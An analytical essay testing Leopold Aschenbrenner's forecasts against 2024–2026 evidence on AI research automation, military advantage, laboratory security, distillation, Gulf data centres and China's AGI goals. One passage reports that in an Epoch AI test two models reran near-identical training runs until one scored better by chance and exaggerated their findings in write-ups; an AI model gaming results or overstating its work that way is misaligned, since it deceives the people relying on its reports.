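Aschenbrenner told Patel that the explosion would start gradually. By 2026 or 2027, there might be an automated engineer that still lacked research intuition but would double the speed of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes something very similar. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

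The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for crediting AI.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Purchases of computing power also drive progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Because output rises with the square root of labour, that takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. These figures give Patel some support, since a tenfold gain in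 labour only doubled the rate of progress, but they also support Aschenbrenner, because progress did speed up and the METR team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Tests of individual models show which parts of research they do well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently a model chooses experiments. They set eight open-ended AI research problems and gave each participant 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The participant decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

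Efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the shortage of computing power because a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well needs half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Opus 5.0, reason at length between experiments, much as Aschenbrenner imagines an automated Radford doing. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the margin of error includes no gain.

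The problems were easier than real research in that participants could get a quick and reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models roughly halved. The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 model solutions they classified contained a new component, but neither did any of the human solutions.

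Models did much worse when the task was to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting techniques it already knew, and Claude Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still could not fully match the human method. The test covers only one invention, but it suggests that these models have trouble carrying out new ideas as well as coming up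 with them.

Other attempts at open-ended research have had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models do research independently without internet access, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily checked answers are poor evidence of how well agents do this work. In its two case studies, agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short of open-ended research.

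How much this matters depends on whether rapid progress needs new ideas or just faster refinement of old ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to sustain ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on small, tidy problems also holds at the scale of a leading laboratory.

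### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner presents the 1991 Gulf War as a victory for technology. The coalition had better sensors, precision missiles, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, and he gives its kill ratio as 100 to 1. The war was one-sided. The coalition defeated an army of hundreds of thousands and lost about 240 of its roughly 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000.

The military analyst Stephen Biddle disputes the explanation. In *Victory Misunderstood*, a 1996 article in the journal International Security, he notes that US Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses. Iraqi units had prepared their positions badly and failed to post proper lookouts. In the computer simulations Biddle used of the tank battle of 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also if the Americans did without their most advanced equipment.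 He concludes that the technology was so deadly because the Iraqis' errors exposed their troops to its full effect.

If Biddle is right, a 20-year lead in technology has no fixed military value. Superintelligence might also widen the gap in skill by planning operations and training crews, but a careful opponent would still do better than Iraq did. The coalition also spent years turning its inventions into working equipment. The first GPS satellite went up in 1978, and the US Army received its first M1 tanks in 1980. A leader in AI would have to build its new weapons and teach soldiers to use them before its rival caught up.

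### Slow adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that this kind of delay largely determines which countries become powerful. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that countries pull ahead less by inventing a broadly useful technology first than by spreading it through their whole economies, often over decades. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using new machine tools in one industry after another, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. If AI follows this pattern, a two-year lead in the best model matters less than how many firms and military units can make good use of an adequate one.

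Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Organisations change slowly, and have good reason to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Automated AI research would speed up the invention of methods, but most of the delay comes in the two later stages.

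Aschenbrenner replies that AGI will be easier to adopt than earlier, weaker systems. Companies have to reorganise their work around a chatbot, whereas a drop-in remote worker could join a project as a new colleague does. He therefore expects many businesses to skip the intermediate systems and adopt the later ones very quickly. In factories, AI would first direct human workers through glasses and earphones. Robots would follow, and robot factories would build more robots. He grants that regulation may stop AI from replacing doctors and lawyers for some time, but expects international competition to force governments to use AI for national security.

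This is more convincing for office work than for weapons. To make a new missile, someone has to obtain the materials, build the production line and test the result. Aschenbrenner tells Patel that robotics is a software problem, which a billion superintelligent researchers would solve. JS Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, say that predictions of this kind about futuristic technology often rest entirely on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

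### Submarines and mobile launchers

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons, and it keeps some of them on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can survive an attack. Aschenbrenner's claim of a decisive advantage therefore depends on destroying these weapons before China can fire them. He suggests to Patel that better sensors and software would find the submarines, and that millions or billions of mosquito-sized drones would then destroy both the submarines and the launchers.

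*The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Superintelligence could make them much more vulnerable, but an attacker would need to destroy almost all of them, because a single surviving missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

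Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will make this possible. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, they accept that AI will improve the search for hidden forces, but argue that submarines have a whole ocean to hide in, launchers can keep moving, and the defender can respond with decoys and other countermeasures. The attacker would also have to find and destroy everything almost simultaneously, with no realistic way to rehearse. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI can also help a defender mislead the systems searching for its weapons.

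Hiding is usually easier than finding, although Aschenbrenner could answer that a defender years behind in AI would lose a contest of deception too. The searcher also faces physical limits. Radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, so it has to rely mainly on sound. A drone the size of a mosquito has little room for a battery, let alone enough explosive to damage a submarine. A superintelligence might find a better method than the one he describes. But until someone identifies one, a country that led in AI could win a conventional war as easily as the coalition did in 1991 and still have to fear nuclear retaliation.

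## Espionage, laboratory security and clusters in the Gulf

A country's lead in AI is useful only while its rivals cannot copy the technology. Aschenbrenner describes three things a rival could take: a finished model's weights, the secret methods for training it, and the computing sites where it runs. The weights would give the rival a working model immediately but would do little to help it build the next one. The secret methods would improve every model it trained afterwards, if it had the chips. Taking a site would give it chips and any weights stored there.

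### Weights and secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids almost the whole cost of developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and an estimate that anyone with the weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Aschenbrenner tells Patel that weights were the smaller worry in 2024, because little depended on GPT-4. He is more concerned about theft once a laboratory has AGI or superintelligence. China could then run the stolen system on its own large clusters, and the United States would lose the lead its better scientists had given it. He wants laboratories to start work on security early because protection against a state takes years to build.

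Aschenbrenner thinks people underrate algorithmic secrets. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, *n* years of progress unknown to a rival are equivalent to having 10^(*n*/2) times as much computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study of how to protect such methods, reports a slightly slower rate, with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

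| Length of the lead in algorithms | Half an order of magnitude a year | Halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times the computing power | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 10 | 8 |
| 3 years | 32 | 23 |
| 4 years | 100 | 64 |

A rival two years behind in algorithms would therefore need a cluster about ten times as large to train an equally good model. But these figures apply only to methods the rival has neither stolen nor worked out for itself, so the value of secrecy depends on how long the rival would take to reinvent them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this time an insight's shelf life and say it can range from weeks to years.

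Patel doubts that secrets can be both easy to steal and hard to reinvent. He argues that Chinese researchers should be able to find an idea themselves if it is simple enough to write on a napkin, and that a spy cannot copy one that depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford. Aschenbrenner answers that a method has several layers: a basic approach that is quick to explain, the many details needed to make it work, and the engineering skill needed for very large training runs. He expects Chinese engineers to acquire this skill on their own. Patel asks why they could do that but not work out the new kind of reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner says "I don't know" and turns to the history of the atomic bomb.

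### Graphite and the copied bomb

The nuclear reactors physicists wanted to build in 1940 needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Two candidates were graphite, which was cheap, and heavy water, which was scarce. Enrico Fermi's measurements in New York showed that pure graphite would work. Leo Szilard, who had been urging secrecy on his colleagues for more than a year, asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way after their colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard. German physicists chose heavy water because a measurement had made graphite look unsuitable. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this a key reason the German project fell so far behind.

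The historian Mark Walker gives a different account in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). The German measurement was wrong because the graphite contained impurities, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army so. Officials judged that purifying enough graphite would cost too much, and they expected to get heavy water from occupied Norway. Early in 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it never funded an industrial-scale effort. Fermi's silence may have delayed the Germans somewhat, but on Walker's account it did not decide the outcome.

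A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Patel replies with a story he heard from Rhodes. After Hiroshima, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, ordered a Soviet scientist to copy the American bomb. The scientist said the American design was not the best one, but Beria told him to build it anyway, or his family would be "camp dust". Patel concludes that the Soviets would have had a better bomb without the stolen design. He adds that several people invented the light bulb at about the same time, and he expects the same to happen with AI methods.

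Historians confirm much of this. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium bomb, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described in detail. The Soviet scientists had good reason to copy first, because they knew the American design worked and a failed test could have cost them their lives. A lighter and more powerful Soviet design followed in 1951. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. By that estimate, the theft saved two or three years. This supports both Patel's point that a capable rival eventually succeeds and Aschenbrenner's point that spying can help it succeed much sooner.

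A more recent case favours Patel. Aschenbrenner told him that China would be stuck at the data wall unless it stole the method for getting past it. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, o1, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole the method. By the table above, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about one and a half times the computing power, far less than ten times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once o1 was on sale, every competitor knew that training a model to think for longer worked.

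A training trick that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret for much longer, as could any method a laboratory used only on internal models. Aschenbrenner expects the most important systems to be internal models that do AI research.

### From start-up to military base

When Patel asks how easy it would be to steal the new methods, Aschenbrenner points to Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024. The framework defined security levels from zero to four, with four meant to resist states, and he says the company placed itself at zero. He assumes that Google has the best security of any AI developer and that the others are about as secure as an ordinary start-up.

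He proposes improving laboratory security in stages, starting with the level of a good trading firm. He says an hour's call with a competitor could give away most of what such a firm knows about making money, yet some firms have kept their advantage for decades. He thinks a private company could reach this level by itself, and that it would be enough against ordinary industrial spies. The comparison is a little optimistic, because trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, while California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, enforces almost no agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

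Aschenbrenner expects Chinese intelligence eventually to put its full resources into spying on AI labs. Researchers would then have to work in rooms built for classified information. The cluster would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like a military base. Employees would need security clearances, and someone would have to check every piece of hardware and outside software. He doubts that companies can do this alone, noting that Russian hackers had recently read the emails of Microsoft executives. Some of the necessary knowledge is also classified. He considers this one of the main reasons for a government project.

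RAND reached a similar conclusion a few days before Aschenbrenner's interview. It defined five levels of protection for model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. Each level is defined by the attackers it should usually stop. The first column below roughly matches Aschenbrenner's stages to these levels.

| Aschenbrenner's stage | RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
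|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up | 1 | Amateurs | Passwords, access management, encryption |
| | 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good industry practice everywhere, outside tests |
| A trading firm | 3 | Criminal syndicates, disloyal employees, industrial spies | Few people with access, monitoring of insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| | 4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Isolated storage, specialised hardware, four layers |
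| A military base run with intelligence agencies | 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight layers |

Level 4 covers the kind of operation a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 covers the few it cares about most, which would surely include an attempt to steal a superintelligence. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory could keep its weights safe without limiting access to a few dozen people at most.

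The large size of weight files helps the defender. If a building's hardware allows only 10 gigabytes to leave each day, copying out a one-terabyte model takes 100 days, which gives guards time to notice. Secrets lack this protection. Participants in the workshop for the 2026 RAND study said that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing work into compartments so that no employee knows the complete method. At the highest security level they propose, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, work from home or travel freely, and some staff may have to live on site.

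Their lower levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, which companies can adopt quickly. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about security in 2024, since much of what he wanted first was ordinary and not very expensive. But better cybersecurity alone would not protect the secrets, since the workshop's participants rated spies who work through people as a serious threat at every level of attacker.

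### The public record

Aschenbrenner's main example of theft was a case prosecutors had opened three months before the interview. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had copied thousands of pages of confidential material, evading the company's monitoring. In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

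In August the judge threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he also found no trial evidence tying Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

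Ding's theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

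The case supports Aschenbrenner's view that defences were weak, since a disorganised thief took thousands of pages from Google, the company Aschenbrenner considered the best protected. It gives less support to his view of who was stealing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors had linked Ding to Chinese technology companies and not to the state. The documents described Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres, so they would have helped a company build a cluster more than train a better model.

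Other public cases are just as unlike the campaign of thousands of agents that Aschenbrenner predicted. RAND counted one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had permanently leaked by early 2024, but the leaks came from people the developers had given access to. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before joining OpenAI, an American competitor. These cases can't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right, because a good intelligence service leaves no trace and companies are reluctant to disclose thefts.

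The largest accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the developer gets neither the original's weights nor its training methods. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and, according to The Next Web, promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

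The accusations come from competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Distillation can also explain only part of Chinese progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovations for at least some of DeepSeek's success with about a tenth of the computing power of its American rivals. If the accusations are right, though, Aschenbrenner's plan has a gap, because an isolated cluster does not stop distillation as long as the company sells access to the model. RAND's security levels include limits on how many questions one customer can ask, but a competitor can get around them with thousands of false accounts. The companies could close the gap only by keeping their best models off the market, but they need the revenue to pay for their clusters.

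The laboratories have tightened their security since 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protection for its most capable models, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could see new algorithms and had moved some systems offline. It is hard to tell how well these measures work. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that no public source states which RAND level the companies have reached, so its speaker can only estimate.

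Level 5 was still a goal in 2026. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared that year and covers data centres built for AI development. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has called for a national effort to reach the level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will themselves make less well-equipped attackers more dangerous. Aschenbrenner predicted that security would stay behind the threat unless the government stepped in, and this part of his forecast has held up.

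### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research because they are meant to keep ideas from different areas apart, and AI researchers often combine such ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict with productivity to be sharper for secrets than for weights, because protecting what people know means restricting conversations, documents and travel. A laboratory that lost a third of its research speed to such rules would lose four months of progress every year, which is as long as the gap between o1 and R1. Strict secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if it delays a rival by more than it delays the laboratory.

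Much safety research is also capability research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of what a thief might have wanted. Someone who obtained the technique before its publication could have made any language model more useful and better behaved. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use. Under Aschenbrenner's rules, a laboratory would have had to decide whether to share it. OpenAI faced a similar choice with o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but also stops outside researchers from checking how the model reached its answers.

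Suspicion would fall most heavily on researchers born in China. MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers working at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Security clearances normally require American citizenship, which would exclude many of these researchers and would have excluded Aschenbrenner, who is German.

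The United States ran a broad campaign against Chinese economic espionage, called the China Initiative, from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that many of the cases against academics involved undeclared links to China but no theft of secrets. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the country.

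Losing such people can do more damage than a leak. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. Fuchs, the Manhattan Project's most damaging spy, had passed his security checks, while the project's security service watched Szilard, who had originally demanded secrecy. The project's military head wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien.

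These objections don't apply to simpler measures. A laboratory can limit access to its weights and monitor how people use them without considering anyone's country of birth. Security designed to stop states is far more burdensome, and its benefit is the least certain. The case for secrecy at that level depends on whether a lead of a year or two would be decisive.

### Clusters in the Gulf

Guarding a laboratory achieves little if its models run in a country that can take them. In 2024 several American companies were discussing large data centres in the Gulf. Aschenbrenner asks Patel whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. He warns that the host country could steal the weights and pass them to China, or seize the chips. Even if it did neither, the possibility that it might would give its rulers influence over how the owners used AGI.

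If a quarter of the computing power were in the Gulf and the hosts seized it, the United States and its allies would have three times as much as the hosts. Patel asks why the ratio matters if an intelligence explosion needs only some minimum number of automated researchers. Aschenbrenner answers that a side with a third as much computing power as its rival could run 33 million researchers against 100 million, perhaps enough to invent new biological weapons. At the rate of algorithmic progress he estimates, a threefold advantage in computing power is equivalent to only about a year of progress, or about five weeks if research ran ten times as fast.

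The ratio would be worse if the chips served a rival that already had its own. If the United States and its allies had 100 units, a quarter of them in the Gulf, and China had 20, a seizure for China's benefit would leave 75 against 45, or 5 to 3. But a seizure would be obvious at once. American companies could stop supplying replacement parts and software, and the host would lose access to every later generation of chips. Theft of the weights is more worrying because it could go unnoticed. Any site that serves a model to customers needs a copy of its weights, even if the training happened elsewhere.

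Aschenbrenner also argues that a data centre used only to run models poses a risk. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on problems repeatedly, so the same chips can also train models. He compares such a site to a uranium refinery.

The companies looked to the Gulf because its governments offered easy money and some executives believed that only an autocracy could build fast enough. Aschenbrenner thinks these executives repeated the mistake of the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted in 1961 that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. He blames American delays on slow permits and on climate pledges that kept companies from using natural gas. Events have supported him, since the largest AI data centres of 2026 are in the United States and American companies found the capital to build them.

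A better argument for working with the Gulf states is that they would otherwise take their money to China. Aschenbrenner grants that this has some merit. He proposes a two-tier coalition in which a small group of democracies would develop AGI and a larger group, including dictatorships, would receive some of its benefits. The Emirates could run last year's models but not host the newest ones. When Patel suggests that the Gulf states already have the upper hand, Aschenbrenner replies that they have money but no leading laboratory, and that they cannot buy Nvidia's best chips without American permission. If so, the threat to turn to China was weak in 2024, because China could not supply comparable chips in quantity.

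He is also suspicious of the argument because it reminds him of the bidding war among governments that OpenAI's leaders had allegedly planned. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an article on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that broadly supports the allegation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* summarises the article. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that the company could instead enrich itself by playing world powers against one another. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates this to 2017, six years before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

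Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every country has to pay because it would be dangerous not to. OpenAI calls this account of the discussions "ridiculous" and says people merely exchanged broad ideas about encouraging nations to cooperate. The New Yorker, which says it saw documents from the time, reports that the plan was popular with executives and that they dropped it after employees talked of resigning. The allegation therefore had some basis, but the plan was an early idea, and there is no sign that it led to the later negotiations in the Gulf.

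American policy has moved away from Aschenbrenner's advice. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have barred approved American companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, or more than 7% in any one other country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. The same month, the US Department of Commerce and the Emirates announced a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI said it would take part through Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus, and that the first 200 MW would open in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply the state-backed company Humain with chips for up to 500 MW of data centres over five years.

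These deals came with conditions. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to prevent the diversion of American technology. American companies would operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42, the Emirati company building it, had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The American government therefore had as much leverage as Aschenbrenner had said, but used it to set terms for clusters in the Gulf rather than to prevent them from being built there.

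The quantities were also modest at first. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If one GB300 does the work of two or three H100s, the two companies together could have 140,000 to 210,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a single American site, to have a million by July 2026. The two companies' allowance is therefore still far below a quarter of the world's computing power. But the finished Abu Dhabi campus would have 5 GW of power, more than twice as much as the largest site Epoch AI expects anywhere in 2028.

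In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. These attacks caused the first serious damage to data centres in the Gulf. Aschenbrenner had worried about what the host countries might do, but data centres there are also within range of those countries' enemies.

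## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will try to steal American algorithms and build larger clusters than the United States can "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI." In 2024 he expected Beijing to change its mind about AGI, but he did not claim that it already had a programme to build it. He compares China to Google in late 2022, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He allows that the party might prove incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to its rule and stifle it, but he still wants the US to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

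Patel asks why a 60-year-old party official would look at a slightly better office assistant and divert a country's electricity to data centres. Aschenbrenner points to COVID, which most people ignored in February 2020. Within weeks, governments were taking measures that had seemed impossible. This shows that governments can change course suddenly, but not that China's leaders would come to share his view of superintelligence.

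Aschenbrenner says he can follow German politics through German newspapers, but he calls China "impenetrable" and admits he has no sense of what its elite is debating. He repeats a second-hand story, which he says may or may not be true, about a Chinese researcher at a conference who said he was the most senior person the authorities would let leave the country for such events. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

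The prediction therefore rests mostly on what China could do. Besides citing China's record of building power stations, Aschenbrenner tells Patel that the country builds about 200 times as many ships as the US. It could also make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as the A100s that trained GPT-4. Huawei's chip cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100, while an H100 did three times the work for $20,000 to $25,000. The Chinese chip gave 40% to 50% as much computation per dollar. Aschenbrenner thinks China could afford the difference, because manufacturing makes up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up at most 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would add less than 24% to the total.

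Aschenbrenner infers China's motive from the Communist Party's ideology, especially its mission of national rejuvenation, and from its record of repression. These make it likely that China's leaders would want a decisive weapon if they thought AGI was one, but they don't show that the leaders think so. Answering that question requires distinguishing the government from Chinese companies, which can pursue AGI without state orders. State support for AI doesn't settle it either, because the government can promote AI without treating it as a military contest.

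### What Chinese companies want

Several leading Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calls it the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, argues that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, a system that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. Robin Li of Baidu was less convinced, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

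Most of these companies define AGI in practical terms. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That is close to Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, but he expects superintelligence to follow. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

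That may be changing. Wu had already named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal in September 2025. Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* concludes that China is not close to automating AI research.

### What the state wants

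The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, first called for the development of AGI in April 2023. The Chinese phrase it used can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a later article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained it as AI that can do many tasks. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it asked for data centres with 1,024 chips, according to ChinaTalk, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

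DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed the discussion in both countries. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and, within weeks, Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The government's next annual work report promised wide use of large models, AI-enabled phones and computers, and more of the existing AI Plus policy.

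Through AI Plus, China aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is, so they fit Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on adoption better than Aschenbrenner's emphasis on a decisive lead.

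China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 was the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The state now owns part of DeepSeek, and Asia Society says investors expect the state to guarantee the company's long-term success.

Chinese funding for AI is large, but it is spread over several years and many technologies. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised one trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips to robotics and new materials. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by the China specialist Kyle Chan. They average more than $160 billion each, about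 nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

Chan writes that when the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. This is the best evidence against a state-led sprint, because a government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would have bought every chip it could. The limits make more sense for a government preparing for a longer contest, in which dependence on Nvidia would give Washington leverage over it.

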